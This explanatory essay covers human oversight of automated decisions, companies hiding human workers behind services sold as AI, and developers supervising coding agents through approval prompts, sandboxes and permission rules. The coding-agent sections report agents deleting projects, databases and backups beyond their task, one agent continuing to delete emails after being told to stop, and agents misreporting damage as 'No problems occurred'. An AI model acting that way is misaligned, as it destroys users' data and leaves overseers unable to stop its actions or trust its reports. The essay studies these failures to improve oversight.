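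The SCHUFA judgment also narrows the loophole, because a company that calculates a score is no longer protected just because a person makes the final decision. But the judgment doesn't cover every influential score. A judge who sees an estimate of reoffending risk and then reads the whole file may be influenced by the estimate without drawing on it "strongly". She meets all the definitions of human involvement above, but the defendant may still want to know how the software reached its estimate.

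Solving that problem requires a right to an explanation even when a human is involved. Metikoš points out that Austria's data-protection authority had already read the GDPR that way in 2020, and he hoped its reading would prevail. He also complained that the proposed AI Act contained no such right. Article 86 of the final Act gives one to people seriously affected by decisions based on the output of most of the Act's listed high-risk systems. They can ask what role the system played even if a person made the decision.

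According to PPC Land, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to turn Article 22 into a set of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. The fact that a human could have made a decision would not rule out automating it. Companies could more often admit that software decides, so they would have less reason to invent a human reviewer, but also less reason to employ a real one.

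### The person decided about

All these tests concern what the reviewer knows, what she may change, and whether she thinks for herself. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that research on human oversight concentrates on the judge, doctor or caseworker who uses the system and neglects the person whose life the decision affects. For Ji, the central question is whether that person can still understand, question and reshape the decision.

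Ji's paper is a philosophical argument, mostly about choices that shape a whole life, such as a career, and it doesn't test any form of oversight. But its criticism fits the legal definitions well. A reviewer in California could have the knowledge and authority the regulations require, and do the required analysis, without ever speaking to the driver. The UK definition doesn't require the reviewer to speak to the driver either. The GDPR gives people a chance to state their case, but mainly as a safeguard for decisions that are lawfully automated, so a company that relies on a human reviewer may not have to offer it.

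The Amsterdam court indirectly came closer to Ji's concern than the definitions do, by treating contact with the driver as evidence that a person had reviewed the case. This makes practical sense because a driver may know things that are missing from the data. For example, a detour that looks like fraud on a map could have been due to a closed road, and a reviewer would have to ask the driver to find that out.

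The tests of the reviewer should still apply, however. A driver who can explain the closed road to a sympathetic employee gains nothing if the employee can't reopen the account. The person affected needs a hearing and someone with the power to act on it, and has to know that he can ask. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system decides about them.

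Ji also observes that systems for challenging a decision usually take its goal for granted. A driver might learn how to raise his rating from 4.4 to 4.6 without having a say in whether drivers should lose work because of passengers' ratings. Even a careful review of his case is unlikely to address that, because the reviewer applies the same threshold.

A lawsuit against Uber that began in 2026 raises this problem on a larger scale. In WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the writ, a foundation acting for drivers in seven countries claims that Uber breaks Article 22 by setting their pay and allocating rides automatically. The foundation's economic experts provisionally estimate that 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. No court has tested these figures. Two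 employees in Kraków could in principle examine every dismissal, but nobody could examine every fare before a driver accepts it. Control over drivers' pay therefore lies mostly with whoever sets the rules, as with Cigna's list.

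## Remote workers behind services presented as automated

Uber pointed to its reviewers because a person's involvement could take a decision outside Article 22. A company that sells automation, by contrast, has a motive to hide its workers, since customers and investors may pay more for a service they think is automated. Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* describes the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing figure that Wolfgang von Kempelen first exhibited in the early 1770s. He would open it to show observers the clockwork, but a man hidden beneath the chessboard controlled the moves by candlelight. The article calls modern versions *fauxtomation*.

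The human role in services presented as automated varies more than it did in the Turk. It ranges from doing the whole job to answering an occasional question while a machine does the rest.

### A shopping app run from a call centre

Albert Saniger founded the shopping app Nate in 2018. A user who found trainers on any shop's website could press "buy" in the app, which would select the size, enter the billing and delivery details and confirm the order. Saniger told investors that AI did all this without human help. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged him with fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, sued him. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), he had raised over $42 million.

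In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says that Saniger bought some AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but that it never completed purchases consistently. Instead, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre, known as "purchasing assistants", placed the orders by hand. The prosecutors put the app's automation rate at "effectively zero percent".

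In February 2020, an investor asked Saniger how often a person had to get involved. The SEC alleges that he claimed an automation success rate of 93 to 97 per cent, or over 99 per cent for Nate's target shops and customers, while people were completing virtually every order. In June 2021, an employee messaged him that the rate was "essentially zero". That month he closed a funding round of about $34 million and sold $3 million of his own shares.

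An employee of one investor tried the app before the firm invested, and the purchase appeared to go through. This was a poor test of automation, because an order looks the same to the shopper whether software or a contractor typed in the address. A slow order might have revealed the contractors, since Saniger had told another investor that orders took ten seconds on average. But the SEC alleges that he kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of possible investors whose orders needed prompt attention. Most of Nate's own staff didn't know either. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate and called the figures a trade secret.

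A natural disaster in the Philippines then held up purchases, and the company set up another call centre in Romania, according to The National's *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (2025). Purchases therefore depended on the contractors. In autumn 2021, Nate added "bots", which Saniger had earlier dismissed as "dumb", but these worked only on websites they had been trained on. Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* quotes an investigation by The Information, a technology-news site, whose sources said that between 60 and 100 per cent of purchases were handled manually during 2021. That range is compatible with the charges if the lower figure dates from the end of the year, when the bots were running.

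The investigation came out in June 2022. Saniger reportedly responded that Nate used "humans-in-the-loop" only for a few purposes, such as payment risk, training and unusual purchases. Companies accused of humanwashing use the phrase to exaggerate human involvement, but here it understated how large the human role was. Nate failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023.

Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges*, 2025). *The First Real Test*, a June 2026 briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes his case as the first about AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement. The court had set a status conference for 5 November 2026, so on that timetable the allegations would not be tested before then.

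### What Presto counted as an intervention

Presto Automation sold a system that took spoken orders at fast-food drive-throughs. The facts are better established than in Nate's case because the SEC made formal findings in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), though Presto settled without admitting or denying them.

Presto first installed technology that belonged to a supplier, Hi Auto, and began deploying its own in September 2022. In the original version of its own system, an order went through four steps:

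1. Software turned the customer's speech into text.
2. The text appeared on the screen of a worker outside the restaurant, often in the Philippines or India.
3. The worker entered the order.
4. Software converted a confirmation into speech for the customer.

Every order needed a worker until June 2023, when Presto began testing a more advanced version of its system that could complete some orders alone. People still entered about 70 per cent of orders for the rest of that year.

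Presto claimed in five filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that its product eliminated human order taking. It also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95 per cent, but it counted an intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in. If staff helped with 50 of 1,000 orders, Presto could report a rate of 95 per cent even when workers overseas had typed in all 1,000.

The figure would have helped a restaurant manager estimate how often the system would interrupt her staff. But it was badly misleading for investors, who needed to know whether Presto would have to hire more people as it grew. Some executives saw the problem, and one warned in January 2023 that Presto was quoting its accuracy to investors without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

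Presto corrected its claims in stages after it learned of the investigation. In November 2023, it disclosed that over 70 per cent of orders needed a human agent. A month later, it explained that this figure applied only to the few restaurants testing the newer version, and that most of the others needed an agent for every order. The SEC ordered Presto not to break the rules again and took the company's weak finances into account. It imposed no fine, according to The D&O Diary.

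### Amazon's reviewers in India

In shops that use Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers take what they want and leave. Cameras and sensors track what they pick up, and Amazon bills them for it. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon would remove the system from its Fresh grocery stores as it remodelled them, and a story spread that workers in India had really been running it.

That story was nearly a year old. The reporter Theo Wayt complained in The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* that it had become distorted as it spread. His May 2023 article reported that over 1,000 Amazon staff in India were working on the system in mid-2022, labelling footage to train the software and checking some purchases. His best-known figure came from an anonymous source who had worked on the technology. Retail Insight Network quotes it as about 700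 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 20 to 50.

Amazon (2024) denied that its checkout system relied on "human reviewers watching from afar". It said that computer vision produced the receipts, and that staff labelled real and computer-generated shopping data to improve the software. But in a statement quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon's checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*, Amazon said staff may also check a "small minority" of visits when the software isn't sure what a shopper bought. Amazon told Scientific American that far fewer people labelled the data than reports had suggested, but it wouldn't give a number.

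The 700 reviews per 1,000 sales could include two different jobs. Some reviewers may label last week's video to train the software, which doesn't change anybody's bill, while others decide whether a shopper took one yoghurt or two, which does affect the bill if they decide before the charge. If all 700 reviews were checks on bills, Amazon's "small minority" would be hard to believe. One confusing visit might also need several reviews, so some later articles may have been wrong to say that people checked 700 of every 1,000 sales. Amazon could clear this up by publishing separate counts of labelled clips and corrected bills.

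The system's removal from the grocery stores doesn't show that it was a sham either. Amazon said that people doing a large weekly shop preferred a trolley that displayed a running total, while Retail Insight Network attributes the removal to labelling that took too much work for too little improvement. But in 2024 Amazon was still expanding Just Walk Out in smaller shops, and more than 140 locations run by other companies were using it.

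### Questions from a self-driving car

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, employs people to answer questions sent by its cars. For example, a car that meets a row of traffic cones may send a remote employee its camera views and a question about which lanes are closed. Waymo calls this service *fleet response* and compared it to phoning a friend in a 2024 post. The employee can answer the question or suggest a path, but Waymo says that its software keeps control of the car and can disregard the suggestion. This arrangement is called *remote assistance*, as distinct from *teleoperation*, in which a remote person steers the car.

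Many people first heard about these employees from a US Senate hearing in February 2026, when Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told Senator Ed Markey that some of them worked in the Philippines. Markey objected that this raised safety and security questions. Waymo later told him in writing that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. Markey also questioned other self-driving companies and reported in March that they had refused to say how often their vehicles needed help. He also reported that Tesla let remote staff drive its cars directly, at low speed, as a last resort.

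If each of the 70 remote assistants helps one Waymo car at a time, no more than 70 of the 3,000 cars, or 2.3 per cent, can be getting help at any moment, so remote staff can't be driving the whole fleet. But if each question took 30 seconds to answer, they could still answer 8,400 an hour, or nearly three for every car. The chief executive of Cruise, a former competitor, said in 2023 that its cars were getting remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

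Waymo differs from Nate most clearly in what would happen without the remote workers. Before Nate had its bots, hardly any orders would have gone through without its contractors. Without Waymo's assistants, most of its cars would presumably drive on until they met something they couldn't resolve, and then stop. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 came close to testing this. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights that day, but that some sent requests for confirmation first, and a surge in these requests caused delays. Cars stood still in the road, and Waymo suspended the service.

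So an assistant's answer can determine whether a car makes one manoeuvre, while the assistant has no part in the rest of the journey. Unlike the contractor, who carried out every step of a purchase, the assistant supplies a fact that the car lacks, though that fact can matter a great deal. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, sent a query about whether a school bus ahead had its warning signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings. A company can therefore truthfully say that its cars drive themselves, but it should also publish how often they request help and how often the answers are wrong.

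### An operator in the living room

The robotics company 1X told customers about remote operators before they paid. When it began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid home robot, in October 2025, it explained that the robot couldn't yet do every chore by itself. Owners can book a 1X employee to operate it remotely for the chores it can't do. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal, who tried NEO before the launch, didn't see it do any task without an operator. Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, told her that early customers had to accept this because 1X needed data from real homes to improve the robot.

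1X says that operators can't connect without the owner's approval, that owners can put parts of the home off limits, and that software can blur people in the operator's view. Lights on the robot show when an operator is in control. At a Tesla event in October 2024, by contrast, guests chatted with the company's Optimus robots and took drinks from them, and some learned only by asking that people were helping to operate the machines.

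Telling the buyer doesn't inform the other people in the home. A child, a visitor or a cleaner hasn't read the terms of sale and may not know what a coloured light means.

| Service | Who acts | Who starts the intervention | How often | Before or after the result | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate (as alleged) | Contractors place the order; bots share the work from autumn 2021 | The app sends them the order | Virtually every order until autumn 2021 | Before | A few insiders; not users, investors or most staff |
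| Presto's own system | A remote worker enters the order from a transcript | The system, by design | 100% in the original version; about 70% in the 2023 pilot | Before | Investors, but only in late 2023 |
| Just Walk Out | Software prepares the bill; staff label data and check some visits | The software when it is unsure, according to Amazon | Disputed: 700 reviews per 1,000 sales, or a "small minority" of visits | Training labels after; timing of checks not stated | The public knows that reviewers exist, but not how many |
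| Waymo | The car drives; staff answer questions | Usually the car | Not disclosed | Before the manoeuvre in question | The public; the Senate also received staffing figures |
| NEO | An operator moves the robot during booked sessions | The owner | Depends on the owner's bookings | During the chore | Buyers, though perhaps not their guests |

### What customers and investors lose

Customers may reveal to a stranger what they meant to reveal only to a machine. A Nate contractor who filled in a checkout page would have seen at least the shopper's address and what she was buying. Nobody has accused the contractors of misusing such details, but shoppers couldn't consider the risk because they didn't know about it.

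The danger is greater with a camera in the home. In 2022, MIT Technology Review investigated pictures taken by test versions of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, had sent the pictures to a contractor for labelling, and gig workers in Venezuela had shared them in online groups. The testers had agreed to let the company collect data, but they may not have expected strangers to look at it.

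Customers may also trust a service for the wrong reasons. Software can usually handle a sudden rush if the company rents more computers, while a call centre has to find and train more people. A shopper who thought Nate was automated might leave her Christmas shopping until the last evening, not knowing that her orders depended on enough staff being on duty.

Investors care about the same difference because it determines what growth costs. If a contractor takes three minutes per order, a million orders require 50,000 hours of paid work and ten million require 500,000. Working software could handle the extra nine million for little more than the price of computing. If 93 per cent of orders had been automated, as Saniger allegedly claimed, people would have handled only 70,000 of the first million. According to the SEC, investors in Nate lost tens of millions of dollars. Matthew Podolsky, then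 the acting US attorney, said that such deception also diverts money from honest start-ups and makes investors doubt real advances.

### What the workers lose

In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri study the people who label pictures, check accounts and do other small online tasks that customers often assume a computer does. They call this *ghost work* because companies often hide it on purpose. They found that workers spent many unpaid hours looking for tasks, and that a platform could withhold their pay or close their accounts without explanation.

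In one of the book's examples, an Uber driver has shaved off his beard, and his selfie no longer matches the photograph on file. The software sends both pictures to a worker in India, who has moments to decide whether they show the same man. If she says no, he can't work that day. Neither of them knows who the other is, so he can't explain that he shaved, and she won't find out if she was wrong.

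Most of the other hidden workers have less discretion. Presto's agents had causal control over single orders and could enter the wrong burger, but they had no say in the menu, the pace of work or what Presto told its investors. Secrecy weakens these workers' position further, because customers can't ask how a company treats workers they don't know exist.

In 2014, Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi introduced the term *heteromation* for arrangements in which a computer system depends on people for essential tasks and the system's owner gains from their cheap or free labour. Unlike automation, which is supposed to take work away from people, heteromation gives them new work that is presented as just using a computer. The term also covers unpaid users, such as people who write the posts that keep a social network going. It arguably covers people who buy NEO too, because recordings of their chores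 help 1X build a better robot.

The concept is so broad that it can blur important differences, such as the one between someone who posts holiday pictures for friends and a contractor who needs the day's pay. Remote work can also be a good job, and disclosure alone wouldn't raise wages. The public learned about Waymo's remote assistants in 2026, but much of the attention went to the country they worked in.

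### The defence that the software is still learning

Companies can reasonably reply that nearly all AI systems need people at first. Software learns to recognise a shopper's hand or a mumbled order from examples people have labelled, and in the meantime workers protect customers by catching its mistakes. Amazon made this argument for Just Walk Out. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that some companies see these workers as an "interim step", though she also blamed a rush to sell products before they work as advertised.

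The defence is strongest when the share of work done by people falls. At Presto, it fell from every order in the original version to about 70 per cent of orders in the pilot. Restaurant Dive reports that the company later announced a version with no remote workers, which called on restaurant staff only when the software couldn't complete an order. Prosecutors say Nate's AI never became able to replace the contractors. Just Walk Out is harder to judge, because the figure of 700 reviews was far above Amazon's target but came from a single point in time.

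Human backup can even slow the software's learning. In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, Presto's new chief executive argued that agents stepped in too often, so the software got too little practice with unusual orders. He was promoting a new approach, but the point is plausible. If an agent takes over at the first hesitation, nobody learns whether the software would have got the order right. Letting the software try carries little risk when the worst outcome is a wrong order, but far more when it is driving a car towards a school bus.

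A company can use remote workers without hiding them. Presto could have told investors in 2022 that people entered every order and that it hoped to reduce the share they handled. 1X took orders for NEO while admitting that an employee might have to operate it. A company that discloses its human backup may raise less money, but its investors can judge whether the software is likely to improve.

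## Coding agents and the approval prompt

Nate's shoppers believed that software was doing work that people did. With a *coding agent*, the software does the work and the customer has to supervise it. A coding agent uses a large language model to edit files, run commands and test the results, often for many steps in a row. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, in which 31 per cent of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026, in which 59 per cent did.

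Many coding agents stop before certain actions and ask the user for permission. The action waits for her answer, so the approval prompt passes the timing test that many office reviews fail. But she may have to answer dozens of prompts for one task, and she may not be able to tell from a line of text what she is allowing.

### One session at the keyboard

*Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026) gives a short example session. A developer types a request to fix a login bug. The agent reads a file, reports a missing check on line 42, shows the lines of code it would add and asks a yes-or-no question. She types "y". The agent saves the file and runs 14 tests, which all pass.

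This prompt is easy to answer because she can read the change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a harder one from OpenAI's agent Codex. The user had asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file outside the project folder. The prompt displayed a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it and then searched it. Only someone who knows the command language could tell that these commands would change a single word. One of the possible answers also allowed Codex to run the same editing command in future without a prompt. Because that command can edit other files too, a user who chose this answer would be agreeing to much more than one changed word.

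The model doesn't run any of these commands itself. It sends each request to an ordinary program called the *harness*, which checks the request against its permission rules, then runs it, refuses it or shows the user an approval prompt. The harness returns the result to the model, which produces the next request, and this can repeat hundreds of times in a session. Permission settings therefore belong to the harness. A user who types "don't touch the database" into the conversation gives the model an instruction but doesn't change what the harness will allow.

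At each prompt, the user is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense. But her "no" doesn't show whether she objects to one command or to the whole approach. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend that permission systems let users distinguish the two.

### From asking every time to never asking

Products offer several ways to reduce the number of prompts, and each changes where the user exercises authority. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval during the work, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accepted written rules.

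With *per-action approval*, the user can veto each action for which the harness shows a prompt. This gives her the most detailed control but takes the most time. Wang, Li and Tian write that one request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts. Answering 60 prompts at 20 seconds each would take her 20 minutes and interrupt her 60 times.

With a *session permission*, or "always allow", a developer approves a kind of action once and the harness stops asking about it. She can still veto other kinds. These permissions tend to accumulate, and Wang, Li and Tian found no product with a principled way to narrow them again. If she clicks "always allow" to get through a tedious task, she may not remember doing so when the next task involves more important files.

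A *sandbox* restricts which files and connections the agent's commands can reach. The user or her employer sets the boundary, and the agent can then work inside it without asking. She no longer approves individual actions there, including the deletion of project files. A sandbox can also block legitimate commands that need something outside it, and some products then ask her whether to run the command without the sandbox.

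With *automated review*, another model examines each proposed action and chooses which ones to send to the user for a decision. Wang, Li and Tian found no product that relied on a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intention. But Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, lists the auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code as an existing example of automated review, so either Wang, Li and Tian used a narrower definition or their finding quickly became outdated.

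In *full auto-run*, which some users call "YOLO mode", the harness runs everything without an approval prompt. All the user can do is interrupt the agent if she sees something wrong in time, or try to repair the damage later.

Coding agents have different default approval settings. Zhong and colleagues compared six and found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot prompted the user before their built-in tools changed a file in the project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor didn't. Developers who keep the default settings can therefore reject an edit before it happens in some products but not in others.

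### What developers approve without looking

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in attention that follows many similar requests for permission. Security researchers knew about it before coding agents existed. Wang, Li and Tian cite research in which people clicked through more than 90 per cent of browser warnings about insecure connections.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven kinds of agent action. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet and outside services.

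About half the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, but they were not clearly more careful about permissions. Of this group, 61 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance.

Reviewing code and approving actions are different tasks. A developer can reread finished code later, but an approval prompt interrupts her other work, and she has to predict what a command will do before she answers. Some effects never appear in the code. For example, an agent can read a password file without changing the program. Only 20 per cent of the developers kept or checked a log of their agents' actions.

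Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possibility is that cautious people read both diffs and approval prompts.

Seventy per cent of developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action.

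The habit of quick approval that these answers describe isn't always a mistake. A developer who has seen the same harmless test command 40 times has little to gain from studying it again. The survey doesn't show how many of the approved actions did damage, so, like a low override rate, it can't establish how much harm the inattention caused. The sample also wasn't random. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions, discarding most of the others because people had answered implausibly fast, and 61 per cent of the remaining respondents came through social media and referrals.

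Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. They found that people weigh the risk and scope of an action, whether it fits the task, how well they know the agent and where it is running. People were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access than with destructive actions or sensitive data. How closely they checked also varied with trust and time pressure. A developer may therefore approve one prompt without looking closely because she has judged the action safe, and the next because she is late for a meeting, but the harness records both approvals the same way. For this reason, the researchers warn designers against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference.

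### The 290 reports of file damage

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm. The others described attacks demonstrated by researchers, or weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. The damage ranged from single overwritten files to whole drives. Among the reports that specified whether the user recovered her files, 40 per cent involved permanent loss of at least some data.

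The researchers traced each report to the model, the harness, the user's review or a combination. The model contributed to 168 reports, for instance by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. The harness contributed to 218 and user review to 105.

In 80 of the 105 reports, the problem was automatic approval, mostly because users had switched the prompts off rather than clicked "yes" without thinking. In 31, a prompt appeared but told the user too little to make an informed choice. At least six reports belong to both groups. Better wording could have helped directly with the 31, but it could have helped with the 80 only by making prompts useful enough that people left them on.

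One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. This was a sensible reason to change the setting, but the permission covered far more than duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

Users also couldn't rely on the agent to tell them about the damage. In 68 per cent of the reports that described what the agent did next, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

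Public reports don't show how often agents cause harm. People rarely write about sessions that go well, and popular products draw more complaints than obscure ones. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, although the researchers checked its output. The reports are better evidence of how things go wrong, and they suggest that the approval prompt is seldom the only weak point.

### Why experienced users interrupt more

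Anthropic has studied records from millions of Claude Code sessions. According to Wu and colleagues' summary of the results, experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than newcomers, but they also interrupted the agent more often. The more frequent interruptions suggest that turning on automatic approval did not mean people had stopped supervising.

Automatic approvals and interruptions can rise together, as a hypothetical session shows. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, four of which the user doesn't want. A newcomer who is asked to approve each action can answer "no" four times. He never needs to interrupt, because the agent has already stopped to wait for him. An experienced user who has switched the prompts off and watches the agent work has to interrupt it four times to get the same result. The two users have equal control over the outcome, even though her record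 shows four interruptions and his shows none.

The newcomer might also have answered "yes" 100 times, in which case the user with no prompts had more control than he did. Neither count measures control by itself. To measure it, researchers would have to know how many of the four unwanted actions each person stopped in time. Experienced users may also give their agents longer and harder tasks, which would give them more occasions to interrupt.

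Developers' reasons for stepping in are consistent with this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. Sixty-five per cent had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction, but only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A developer who notices after two minutes that the agent is rewriting the wrong page has lost two minutes, and stopping it to explain again is probably a better use of her attention than approving each line.

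Interrupting an agent is a poor defence against an action that is fast and hard to reverse. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cursor agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds while working on a routine task. That is slightly less time than drivers in the studies Wagner cites needed to regain basic control of an automated car. In another case, a director at Meta saw an agent called OpenClaw deleting emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued. It had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she got to her computer and ended the program.

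Users can see fewer approval prompts without losing control if they are watching, the agent works slowly enough to follow, and they can undo what they notice late. A developer who turns off the prompts and leaves the agent unattended does not meet these conditions.

### Twelve ways the interaction fails

Wang and colleagues drew these cases from a larger study of how people and AI agents fail together. They searched two public databases of AI incidents, screened 950 candidates against the original news reports and kept 695. They grouped the failures by what went wrong between the person and the system. An incident counts as *low autonomy* if a person took part in each of the system's contributions, and as *high autonomy* if the system made decisions and acted on them between the points where a person took part. One incident can appear in several rows of the table.

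| Stage | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| During the work | They can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| During the work | They can't see what the agent is doing | 19 | 19 |
| During the work | They can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| During the work | The agent goes beyond what they delegated | 170 | 91 |
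| After an error | Nobody notices before the error has effects | 114 | 38 |
| After an error | People see the failure too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| After an error | They try to stop it or hand over to a human, and fail | 25 | 17 |
| After an error | They can't undo or correct it | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifts from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Over time | Old permissions spread to new activities | 16 | 28 |
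| Over time | People become dependent on the agent | 49 | 5 |

High-autonomy cases are the majority in only two rows, and both concern approval. In one, people notice a failure too late when no approval prompt appears between the decision and the damage. In the other, permissions spread when an earlier approval is used in place of a new one. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of such differences, because the databases contain only publicised incidents. Their collection also includes chatbots, voice assistants and cars, so the totals aren't specific to coding agents.

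Their main argument, which doesn't depend on the counts, is that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how somebody has set up the agent as well as on how good the model is. The same model might propose deleting the same folder in two offices, one with an approval step and a backup and the other with neither. But they don't think an approval step is enough, because it may be missing for the one operation that matters, or people may come to approve everything.

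### Rules that mostly said "ask me"

An alternative to repeated prompts is to let people write their own rules beforehand. Yan tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

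Some participants approved or refused each action. Others saw only the ten actions a model picked for them. The rest first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided | Average prompts | Actions beyond the task that were blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
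| The user, every time | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the user | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules had the least protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved each action. They also blocked less than the group with the model reviewer, but that gap was smaller and wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time either, because people had to set them first, although the saving might grow over more than one day.

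Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and when asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 actions beyond the task that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and only 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule.

When a prompt for one of these actions appeared, people with rules approved it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for people who were asked about every action. Part of that gap could come from who saw the prompts, because a person who would have refused access to her bank records may have written "never" and so received no prompt about them. But this can't explain the whole gap, because across all seven actions for everyone, whether or not a prompt appeared, 60 per cent went ahead in the group with rules and 40 per cent in the group asked about every action.

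Perhaps people who have just written a rule feel that they have already dealt with the danger, but the experiment didn't test that. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the group with rules, so the groups may differ in ways unrelated to permissions.

An action beyond the task isn't necessarily unwelcome, either. In the group asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, while only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Some participants may have been glad of the extra help. But the people with rules approved all seven actions more often than the others did, including the public announcement, and the outcomes matched their earlier preferences no more closely than the model reviewer's did. They felt about as much in control as everyone else, a result similar to that of the placebo sliders, although their controls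 worked.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues think there is a more basic problem than too many prompts. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", partly because skills fade without use, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. The user of an agent also has to pursue her own goal, follow the agent's plan, assess each request as an expert would and foresee its consequences. With so much to do, people take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers assumed that the agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed the tests.

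Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their models. If a tired user approves a confident summary because it is easy to skim, and the company counts that approval as a success, it may train the next model to write more such summaries, which makes careful review harder still. This can happen without anyone intending it, as long as users sometimes approve work that good judgment would reject. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and don't show that it has happened in a coding product.

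The evidence for the wider argument is uneven. One cited study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay isn't the same as supervising an agent. The survey by Wu and colleagues is more relevant. Eighty-three per cent of developers said agents reduced their workload, yet 63 per cent found at least half of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to admit this. But the researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they can't show whether there was a decline or whether supervision caused it.

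Critics could answer that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to assess, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They have a point that this is harder, but the Claude Code records somewhat support the critics, because experienced users seem to replace one form of supervision with another. Whether their interruptions catch the serious mistakes is unknown.

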